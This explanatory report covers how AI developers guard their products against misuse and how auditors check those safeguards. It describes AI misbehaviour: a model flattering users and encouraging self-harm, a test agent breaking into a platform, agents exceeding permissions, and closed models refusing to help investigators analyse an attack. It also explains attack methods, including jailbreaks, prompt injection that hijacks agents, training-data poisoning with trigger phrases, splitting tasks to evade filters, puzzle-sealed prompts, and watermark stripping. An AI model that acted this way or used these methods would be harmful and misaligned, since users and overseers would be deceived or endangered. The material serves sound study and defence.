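# Technical safeguards AI companies use against misuse of their own products, and how outsiders check them

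## What the safeguards are and what it means for one to work

Companies that offer general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, image generators and agents that carry out tasks on a computer, build technical measures into their products to keep them from causing or assisting harm. The industry calls these measures safeguards or mitigations. Most target misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a product to do harm against the developer's rules. Some also protect people from harm that no user intended. Safeguards range from choosing training data to closing a customer's account.

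Regulators and auditors have to judge whether a safeguard works, but "works" can mean several things. A filter can block nearly everything it should in a company's own tests but be missing from one of the company's apps. Even a filter in every app can leave the number of victims unchanged.

### The risks

Much of what developers publish in their safety policies concerns help with weapons and cyberattacks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. The line is harder to draw for cyberattacks, because attackers want the same coding skill that customers pay for. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one response. When the company's software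 detects that a user may be trying to generate malware, it can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a few cases, stop the reply.

Fraud is a more everyday kind of misuse. Clifford writes in *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide for policymakers from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4, that outside researchers used jailbreaks to get earlier models to write phishing emails aimed at particular people. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

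Sexual images of real people became a public scandal around the turn of 2026, when users of the social network X could ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The New York Times (2026) estimated conservatively that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated over eleven days. From this it estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including some 23,000 of children, as Engadget reported in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The estimate for children is much less precise because it rests on only about a hundred images in the sample.

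Harm to minors extends beyond Grok. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that modified versions of freely downloadable image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Children may also come across unsuitable material. The *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, opened by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, covers children's access to pornography as well as illegal images.

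A model can give biased answers even when the user means no harm. It may answer a question about a job or a medical treatment differently because the prompt mentions someone's race, and Anthropic tests for this before release by including attributes such as gender, race or religion in its test prompts. When someone hijacks an AI agent, the user is the victim. In an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, a stranger hides instructions in web pages, emails or files that the agent reads. The agent may follow them, and one with access to a mailbox could then forward its contents. Anthropic added protections against prompt injection before launching a tool that lets its model Claude operate a computer.

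Companies' safety frameworks for their most advanced models give less emphasis to sexual images made without consent than to some other risks, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. The report's summary of the framework from xAI, which makes Grok, lists malicious use (including weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons) and loss of control.

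### Where the safeguards sit

Developers can intervene at several points in a product's life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes many of the same measures and weaknesses as *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. The last column concerns open-weight models, which let anyone download their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

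| Stage | What the developer does | Main weakness | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes material that would teach the model a dangerous skill | Much of biology and computer security is both useful and dangerous | Stays in force, though others can teach the model the missing material |
| Model training | Trains the model to decline harmful requests and to resist known attacks | Attackers keep finding new attacks | Lasts until someone retrains the model |
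| Moment of use | Runs a classifier (a separate, usually smaller AI system that labels text or images as allowed or harmful) on requests and answers | Blocks some legitimate requests and costs computing power | Whoever runs the model can leave it out |
| Accounts | Looks for patterns across a user's conversations, bans abusers, and may reserve some functions for vetted users | Abuse and honest research can look alike, and close watching intrudes on privacy | The developer has no accounts to watch |
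| Output | Adds a watermark (a hidden statistical signal) or a signed record of how the file came about | Editing can remove or forge the mark | Whoever runs the model can leave it out |

A developer that hosts its model can use all of these safeguards because the model runs on servers it controls, every request passes through its software, and it can change any part of the arrangement after release. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year. People download it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop the use of existing copies.

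When someone downloads and runs an open-weight model, the developer can't see how they use it. Clifford pointed out that changing a few lines of code removes the filters. Training a model to refuse is only a little more durable. Clifford cites a study that put the cost of undoing it at under $200 for several of Meta's Llama models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that removing harmful material from the training data protects against hostile retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. The result may depend on how the developer removes the material, since Casper and colleagues also cite an ineffective attempt on gpt-oss. Protections inside the weights remain at an early stage, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models.

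### Layers

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Suppose a model's own refusals, a filter on requests and a filter on answers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of harmful requests get past all three.

The whole gain depends on the layers failing independently. If all three fail on the same requests, the extra two add nothing and 10% still get through. Real systems probably lie somewhere in between. If half of what each layer misses is a blind spot shared by all three, at least 5% get through, which is fifty times the figure for independent layers.

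Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) recommends layers of safeguards with "uncorrelated failure modes". Such layers can be hard to build. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, are versions of Claude, so a harmful request that the model fails to recognize may also get past the classifier. An identity check or an analysis of an account's activity over several weeks uses different information, so it is more likely to fail in different cases.

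A 10% miss rate is measured on a fixed set of test requests, but attackers choose what they send and can reuse any request that gets through. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks tailored to each layer in turn defeated systems with several layers. An auditor therefore wants to know the miss rate of the whole stack under deliberate attack, as well as the rate for each layer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers test components separately to find weak ones and together to find faults that arise only when they interact.

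### Misses and false alarms

A filter can miss a harmful request (a false negative) or wrongly block or flag a harmless one (a false positive). A developer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In biology, false positives affect scientists with legitimate questions, a problem that the Frontier Model Forum lists among the limits of automated filters.

Percentages give a poor feel for how many false positives there will be. Take a service with 10 million chats a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter that catches 95% of the harmful chats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a day it produces:

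- 0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms, with 5 harmful chats missed;
- 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine because harmful chats are rare (they have a low base rate). Better engineering helps less than one might expect. A filter with a tenth of the false-positive rate would still raise about 1,000 false alarms alongside its 95 true ones. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless chat in 100,000.

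Whether this matters depends on what the company does with an alarm. If the filter only withholds an answer, it interrupts one harmless chat in a thousand, which many companies would accept. If the company closed an account after every alarm, about 99 of every 100 closures would affect someone who had done nothing wrong. Staff can check alarms before acting on them, but checking 10,000 alarms a day at five minutes each would take more than 800 staff hours daily. It therefore makes sense that Anthropic uses a range of responses, from steering a reply to warning a user, and terminates accounts only in severe cases.

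A company's advertised catch rate is of little use for judging a filter without the false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of real traffic that is harmful. The base rate is the hardest of these to obtain, because outsiders do not see the traffic and the company can count only the harmful chats it finds.

### Four claims a company may make

When a company says its product is protected, it may mean that a safeguard exists, that it is switched on, that it stops a stated share of test attacks, or that it reduces real-world harm. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

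Documents and code can settle whether a safeguard exists. Auditors hired by the company can inspect them, and regulators can demand them, but the public may learn nothing. Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January 2026 to ask what steps it had taken to protect its UK users, and X replied by the 9 January deadline. When a member of the public asked for the reply, Ofcom said it could not disclose it. Even an inspector with full access can fail to notice that a safeguard is missing if the company decides which products to list. X has produced three annual risk reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that none of these reports assessed Grok.

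The second claim is that the safeguard is on for every user and in every version of the product. In mid-January X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The block applied only where such images are illegal, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app was still undressing people in pictures. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the announcement and kept its investigation open. Journalists and researchers can check such a claim from outside by trying the product through each app and from several countries. They cannot observe how a company monitors accounts, or tell from a refusal whether the model or a filter produced it.

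Test results depend on which requests are tested and how many attempts are allowed. Clifford reports that OpenAI cut GPT-4's rule-breaking responses by 82%, and that people jailbroke the model within 24 hours of its release. Both can be true because an average over a set of requests does not describe what a determined person can find. Bengio and colleagues, who use "prompt injection" broadly for inputs that attackers craft to get round safeguards, found that skilled attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time against models released up to mid-2025. If the tries were independent, a single try would succeed only about 7% of the time, and a company could truthfully publish either number.

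Independent researchers and government testers, such as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, can do their own red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The choice of attackers, their instructions and the number of rounds can all change the result, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions, and a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

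Whether a safeguard reduces harm in the world matters most to the public, but companies rarely test it. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources writes in *Second key update* that developers' safety commitments are difficult for outsiders to verify. One of X's reports had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The report left Grok out, so outside counts of Grok's images do not strictly contradict that rating, but they show that it poorly described what people encountered on the platform.

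Counting of that kind works for public posts but not for a private conversation about a pathogen, and a fall in blocked requests may only mean that the people who made them have moved to an open-weight model. Regulators and courts are better placed than most outsiders because they can compel a company to hand over internal records and can start from an injury that has already happened. But they tend to act late, and Ofcom and the European Commission opened their investigations of Grok after the images had spread. Hiscott and Hendrycks note in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026) that lawsuits against AI companies are multiplying. One complaint against xAI, cited by Vergnolle, alleges that the company failed to implement "industry-standard guardrails". A court that rules on that allegation will first have to decide what the industry standard is.

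## Arguments for and against treating misuse as a technical contest

Many people who build safeguards, and many officials who rely on them, describe misuse as a technical contest in which someone finds a new way to abuse AI, defenders respond with a better technical measure, and the abuser looks for a way around it. If this view is right, a failed safeguard needs an upgrade, and regulators should mostly ask for stronger filters and faster updates. If it is only partly right, regulators also have to ask about problems that no upgrade will fix.

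### Who says it, and about what

The idea of treating misuse as a technical contest came from computer security. In an April 2016 speech about defending networks, China's leader, Xi Jinping, said, "We must counter technology with technology, manage technology with technology" (DigiChina's English version, *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*). Xi had state-level hackers in mind, and complained that China was still using "broadswords and spears" against planes and artillery. He also said that absolute security was unattainable and that neither companies nor government could abandon their responsibility.

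Chinese writers now apply the slogan to AI, often in the short form 以技治技 (governing technology with technology), and speak of 技术对抗 (technological confrontation). A court case in Hangzhou prompted some of this writing in October 2026. Two people had used AI to animate faces in photographs from the internet, which got them past a shopping platform's face check and into nearly 30 accounts. In *热点回应丨“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级*, 崔 (2026) interviewed Wei Jiaqi of Tianyi Security about the case. Wei sees AI safety shifting from static prevention to a continuing contest between technology that generates fakes and technology that detects them.

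A reporter for 京报网 wrote in *AI鉴伪，如何“道高一丈”?* (2026) that problems created by technology still have to be fought with technology. The article was about RealAI, a Beijing company that sells deepfake detection to banks and government departments. A team there tracks new models and forgery tools each week and tries to reproduce their fakes. According to 雷's *大模型安全测评不能只凭 “聪不聪明”* (2026), another security company, 360, uses the phrase 以模治模 (governing models with models), but it applies the phrase to AI agents that leak data or exceed their permissions, which is a different problem from deliberate misuse.

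The idea has American supporters too. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, asked the government to support "AI that can fight back". *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) states the idea in its title.

These speakers are talking about two different contests. In one, a developer guards its own model against misuse by its users. In the other, a bank or shopping platform defends itself against fakes that strangers may have made with any tool. Most of the Chinese articles are about the second, where the defender has no control over the model that made the fake. Success in one is weak evidence of success in the other. Several of the people who describe misuse as a contest also sell the defences, so a regulator has reason to ask them for test results.

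### Why defenders might win

Software works at a speed and scale that officials cannot match. *如何应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪？* (张, 2026) reports that China's police carried out more than 600 inspections of AI services in the first half of 2026 and took enforcement action more than 30 times. A service with 10 million chats a day handles 600 chats in about five seconds. Criminals also work at scale. Yang Jinwei of RealAI told 京报网 that gangs package their attack tools for sale, and that a gang that has broken one identity-checking system can attack every institution that bought it. By the same logic, the supplier can fix the system for all of those institutions with one update.

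The claim that attacks get harder with each round is more contested. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the security of AI models, spent a decade studying how attackers fool machine-learning systems and for most of that time expected the attackers to keep winning. In a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave reported a change of mind, saying that where models give long, detailed help with harmful requests, "it seems like it's defense dominant with the right technologies".

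Part of the reason is that misusing a chatbot takes more steps than fooling an image classifier. In the classic experiments, an attacker adds faint noise to a picture and needs the classifier to mislabel it only once. A chatbot that helps with a weapon has to understand the request and keep cooperating for thousands of words, while other software reads its answers and often its reasoning. Suppose a monitor has only a 5% chance of detecting something wrong in each of 50 exchanges, and the chances are independent. It then misses the whole conversation with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. This repeated checking also affects honest users, because a harmless conversation of the same length gives the monitor 50 chances to raise a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per exchange, about 5% of such conversations would set one off.

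Attackers also now have to get past several kinds of defence and keep their attacks working. Gleave's team needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak (one that works across a whole class of harmful requests) in the best-protected models. Retraining a large model is slow, but a developer can retrain a separate filter cheaply once it learns of an attack. Gleave compares such jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws still unknown to the maker. An attacker can use one quietly for a while, but heavy use exposes it.

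Making jailbreaks more expensive to find can make fraud unprofitable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a fraudster earns $10 each time a jailbreak works. If the jailbreak costs $300, which is more than FAR.AI paid for each one it found in the weaker models, the fraudster breaks even after 30 uses. If finding it instead takes $15,000 worth of expert time and the developer fixes the flaw after 500 uses, the fraudster takes in $5,000 and loses $10,000 overall. This calculation is less reassuring for someone who wants instructions for a single weapon, because that person may need the jailbreak for only one project.

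Bengio and colleagues point to some evidence to the contrary, that getting round safeguards is becoming easier relative to building and maintaining them. Their main example is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data. As few as 250 documents can make a model misbehave when a chosen phrase later appears in its input. This attack differs from persuading a hosted chatbot to help with misuse, so Gleave could be right about chatbots even if the balance is shifting towards attackers elsewhere.

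Gleave is optimistic, but a government or a rich criminal gang can still break every model FAR.AI has tested, and the team has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model. Gleave expects that if all American companies adopted the best protections, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. Blocking dual-use requests, which can serve attack or defence, can also hinder defenders. After an OpenAI test agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, investigators had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model because the closed models refused to help.

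If developers allow dual-use requests, as Gleave thinks they must, some abuse will get through and the rest of society will have to cope with it. Some hospitals take more than a year to update their software, and they would need to do it in days. AI could help by rewriting old programs in safer languages. But it can't rewrite the human genome to resist viruses, and vaccines designed faster would still need trials and factories. For these reasons, Gleave expects safeguards on models mainly to give society time to adapt.

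### Objections and replies

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the contest often takes place in the wrong spot. A phishing email is an ordinary email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to open a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model is not shown, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They say the same of disinformation, where someone can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. A more capable model would not help, because the request does not contain the information needed to recognise the misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the harm arrives, such as email scanners and lists of malicious links.

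They allow exceptions. A model should always refuse to make sexual abuse material involving children, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Their list at first included intimate images of adults too, but they removed these after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person in the picture consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to block all nudity, since that inconveniences honest users much less than blocking all emails would. By that reasoning, Grok could have refused all requests to undress people in photographs, whatever the context.

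A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of these points but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's title is too sweeping. It argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that deciding which takes skill. The two sides are fairly close, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not call work on the model useless.

Account records are a stronger answer because they supply some of the missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider it far easier to judge an account with hundreds of queries than a single request. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers need an account history, tied to at least a pseudonym, to handle ambiguous requests. The model would be cautious with new customers, who could earn more latitude over time. At present, people get round bans by buying accounts from resellers, and services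 that pass requests on to several developers may not tell them who sent each request. Gleave suggests a deposit of perhaps $500, which would make losing an account expensive without requiring customers to show an identity document. Even a complete account history would not show what a customer did with an email after copying it, so an auditor needs to check, for each kind of misuse, whether the developer could see evidence of harm at all.

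A second objection is that technical fixes push aside law and the duties of institutions. Rules in force in China since September 2025 require platforms to check files for hidden marks of AI origin and to flag content that looks synthetic. In October 2026 the actress Wu Yue found an account that used her face and voice to sell skincare. 央视网's *AI换脸明星带货泛滥，维权难点到底在哪？* (2026) reported that the product had sold 16,492 units and that the video carried a notice that it contained AI-generated content. The broadcaster concluded that such labels had come to protect infringers. 经济日报's *识别AI仿冒平台需担起责任* (2026) reports that people who post videos on the main Chinese platforms can choose whether to declare them as AI-made, and asks whether the notices help consumers or excuse the platform.

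The face-check case raised a similar complaint. Some platforms buy their checks from a supplier, and when something goes wrong, each side can blame the other. A 2026 commentary in 法治日报, *“AI盗脸”案暴露平台核验代差*, argued that a platform keeps its duty to protect personal data even if it buys the tool from someone else. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) makes the wider case for government action. It treats managing AI risk as a collective action problem, in which companies need common minimum standards that self-governance will not supply.

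But hardly anyone who uses the slogan proposes to do without law. In *让人工智能在法治轨道上向善而行*, Zhong Ruiyou (钟, 2026), the chief prosecutor of the city of Jinhua, treats 以技术管技术 (managing technology with technology) as one step in a sequence. Compliance rules come first, then software that detects dangerous prompts and accounts during use, and afterwards rules on evidence and fault. Wei also wants the law to hold offenders and platforms accountable.

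Law on its own can also be slow and weak. Wu's complaints to the platform brought no quick result, and the video came down only after she protested in public, when thousands of people had already bought the product. The Hangzhou court ordered the two offenders to apologise and pay 5,857 yuan in damages, about 200 yuan per account, which by itself would deter few people. On this evidence the objection applies to platforms that use a label or a supplier as an excuse, and much less to the prosecutors and engineers who talk of confrontation. Regulators seem to agree about labels, since a campaign they began on 30 September forbids platforms to relax their checks on a video because it is labelled.

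The third objection concerns incentives. If people think safety depends on having the right technology, a company gains by announcing that technology, whether or not anyone can check it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a developer has little reason to look hard for misuse it could not prevent, because if it found any, it would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous product. They wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable evidence on how well account monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little.

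虎嗅网's *管住AI，成了一门新生意* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on securing AI will rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to nearly $7.7 billion in 2028. People in the Chinese industry expect most customers there to pay only after a costly incident or when regulators require certification. A customer who needs only the certificate has little reason to pay more for a filter that works better.

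Comparative tests are a partial remedy. FAR.AI ran the same set of about 1,500 attacks against models from four companies and found large differences, which no company's own announcement would have revealed. Gleave also credits developers with publishing their main methods, though not the details, and some secrecy about a filter is reasonable because attackers could use the details to get around it. But outsiders lack a common scale of severity. When FAR.AI told one developer about a jailbreak it considered serious, the developer said the problem was not on its roadmap, while another developer treated the same kind of output as an emergency. Companies could publish the severity scales they use without helping attackers much, and auditors could then see what each company counts as a failure.

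### Three proofs about what cannot work

Safeguards would still have some limits even if every company were honest and well funded. Three groups of researchers have proved that certain safeguards cannot give a complete guarantee. Each proof rests on assumptions that determine how much it matters for a real product.

David Glukhov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, considered a user who splits a harmful task into parts. They assume that each part has ordinary uses, that the user knows how to divide the task and combine the answers, and that the filter judges each part without seeing the others. A filter that allows ordinary requests will then allow every part, so the user obtains the whole, and blocking the parts would also block everyone who wants them for ordinary reasons.

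The filter in the earlier example wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless chats. If someone splits a task into ten parts that each look harmless, the chance that the filter flags at least one is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. In a later paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), Glukhov and colleagues measured how much a series of answers reveals about a forbidden one. They showed that a developer can cap that amount, but the cap also takes useful information away from honest users.

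The second assumption helps defenders somewhat, because someone who can divide up a weapons project and assemble the results already knows a good deal, so novices gain less from this approach than experts. A developer can also undermine the third assumption by examining all of an account's requests together, or by reserving the riskiest parts for vetted customers. Neither measure helps if the user spreads the parts over several accounts or several companies' models.

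Sarah Ball and colleagues (2025) studied filters that are weaker than the model they guard, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Developers usually want such filters, because running a second model as large as the first on every request would roughly double the cost. The proof uses a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can seal quickly but that nobody can open without a set number of computing steps, one after another. The argument then runs as follows:

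1. The filter can carry out fewer steps than the model.
2. A user seals a harmful request in a puzzle that takes more steps than the filter has and fewer than the model has.
3. The filter cannot tell this puzzle from one with a harmless message inside, so it must pass both or block both.
4. The model opens the puzzle and answers.

The proof still holds if a filter blocks everything that resembles a puzzle, because Ball and colleagues disguise the sealed message as an ordinary prompt. They also prove a related result for filters on answers. Both results depend on unproved but widely accepted assumptions in cryptography. The result on prompts is that, for some models, no filter that uses little computation is enough. A given commercial chatbot may not be one of these models, since it would have to solve the puzzle reliably and then agree to help.

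The proof does not cover protections inside the model, such as training it to refuse once it has understood the request, or filters with as much computing power as the model. Many developers now use probes, small classifiers that read the main model's internal signals. This lets them use what the model has understood with little extra computation. Gleave warns that anything that makes those signals misleading may also mislead the probe. An attacker who relies on puzzles must also get the model to do a long and unusual computation, which costs money and which a monitor of the model's reasoning could notice.

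The last proof is in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), where Hanlin Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if nobody can remove it without noticeably lowering the content's quality. They assume that an attacker can judge whether an altered version is still as good, and can make small random changes that often preserve quality. They also assume that enough of these changes can turn one good answer into practically any other.

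The attacker doesn't need the watermark's secret key. They keep making changes to the text and discard any that make it worse. After enough rounds, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the original prompt. A detector can flag only a small share of those answers, or it would wrongly flag text that people wrote themselves. If it flags 1% of unmarked texts, it will therefore flag about 1% of the altered ones.

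A weaker watermark that survives a stated list of edits, such as cropping or light rewording, is still possible. Removing a watermark by Zhang's method also costs money. If a text needed 500 changes at a hundredth of a cent each, the attacker would pay five cents. That is negligible for a single forged letter, but a spammer with a million messages would pay $50,000. A company that advertises a robust watermark should therefore say which edits the watermark survives and how much it costs to remove by other means.

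## Developers' experiments with refusals, filters and agent defences

Although there is a proof that no filter can be perfect, developers still try to find out how good ordinary filters are. They attack their own safeguards, or pay others to, and run new filters on real traffic to see how much the filters would block. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed series of these experiments on the filters around its model Claude. OpenAI and Google have described similar filters.

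### Refusal training

Before adding any filter, developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If raters rate a polite refusal above instructions for making a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse. In adversarial training, developers collect prompts that fooled the model and train it to refuse them. Bengio and colleagues note that raters can be inconsistent or wrong, and that developers still struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough to cover every use.

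Refusal training is weak against people who disguise what they want. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, gathered jailbreaks that worked on a version of Claude without refusal training. The ordinary version blocked only 14% of them.

Results can also worsen from one model to the next. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for vetted customers, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better in Anthropic's chat app, where it receives standing safety instructions. Businesses that build products on a model often write their own instructions, so an auditor should ask which set-up produced a published refusal rate.

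### How a classifier learns what to block

Sharma and colleagues built their classifiers in four steps:

1. Staff wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of what to forbid and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden side includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed side includes explaining high-school chemistry.
2. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote requests covering the whole list, with harmful and harmless answers to them.
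3. Software multiplied these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. An AI model also wrote new attacks.
4. Anthropic added harmless text from contractors and trained a Claude model to tell harmful material from harmless.

The allowed entries on the list keep the classifier from flagging all chemistry. An auditor can also read the list, whereas it is harder to inspect what a filter has learned from labelled examples alone. But the list only records what Anthropic intended, and the classifier may have learned something slightly different.

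The 2025 system used one classifier for the user's request and another for Claude's answer. After each token (a word or part of a word) that Claude wrote, the second classifier estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Waiting until the answer was finished would have given the classifier more text to judge, but users would have had to wait too.

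Sharma and colleagues first decided how many false positives they would accept, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit was half a percentage point of extra refusals on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations. A company that accepted more false positives could have reported a higher catch rate with the same classifiers.

### Anthropic's tests in 2025 and 2026

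Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. No single jailbreak got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

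Anthropic then built a practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of attempts in an automated test that used kinds of jailbreak left out of its training. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The paper describes no human attack on this version, so the thousands of hours that people spent attacking the prototype don't show how well this version, with its low refusal rate, would resist them.

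The 0.38% figure comes from about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. The rate also depends on how much the filter covers. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's longer list of weapons topics, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a weapons project has many steps. Under the strictest grading, the most successful attacker against the prototype got full answers to six of the ten questions. Someone with a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten independent steps would have about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of getting all ten. Real steps are not independent, and people can look elsewhere for what is missing, so the true protection is probably smaller. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants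 in a bug bounty (a programme that pays people for finding flaws) found one universal jailbreak for the first-generation system.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request, since some answers look harmless on their own. This "exchange classifier" was harder to bypass but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it to screen everything and pass on only the suspicious cases.

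The last change was to use a probe for the first check. As a model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized open-weight model, where a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. One odd word can produce a high score, so they average the scores over neighbouring tokens.

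In the finished system, the probe reads everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a small Claude model trained as a classifier. For those cases the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, so the probe's strong sign of harm outweighs the classifier's weak sign of safety. The combination works better than two ordinary classifiers because the probe and the classifier share fewer errors than two classifiers do. This partly answers the worry that filters built from Claude share Claude's blind spots, although the probe still depends on what Claude has recognised.

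In the earlier two-stage design, the first classifier used about a third as much computation as the second and read all traffic, while the second read about 10%. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the computation needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. Using a probe that needs almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of traffic cuts this to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction. Anthropic estimates that the whole system requires roughly 1% more computation.

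The table compares the four designs. Here, a "serious weakness" means an attack that gets more than five of eight weapons questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts by red-teamers | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost (2025-style design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
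| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large and easy to believe, but the gain in security is less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. If the system were no better than the 2025-style design, 198,000 attempts would turn up an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between some rounds. The final system is probably at least as strong as the old one, but one weakness is too little evidence to estimate the improvement.

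A bug bounty can also miss jailbreaks that better attackers would find. Nobody in the bounty produced a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier design, but experts outside it did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system in the background on live traffic and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%, which it describes as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073% for a system of the old design, which makes the drop about a third. The second comparison is probably fairer because the same team measured both systems. The claimed fortyfold saving in compute is relative to the compute-heavy exchange classifier. Relative to the 2025-style design, the saving is about 29-fold.

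### Filters at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also checks conversations in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first identifies conversations about biology, and only those go to a second check that uses more computation. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak instead. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an attack, but OpenAI's approach sends even harmless biology conversations, such as homework help, to the second stage.

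The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with those models, gives a catch rate of 98.7% for an earlier filter. Red-teamers had spent about a thousand hours collecting 309 unsafe conversations about biological threats, and the filter missed four when OpenAI replayed them. OpenAI pointed out that a replay does not include attackers who change their approach after being blocked. Anthropic's red-teamers could change their approach, so the two companies' numbers do not show whose filter is better.

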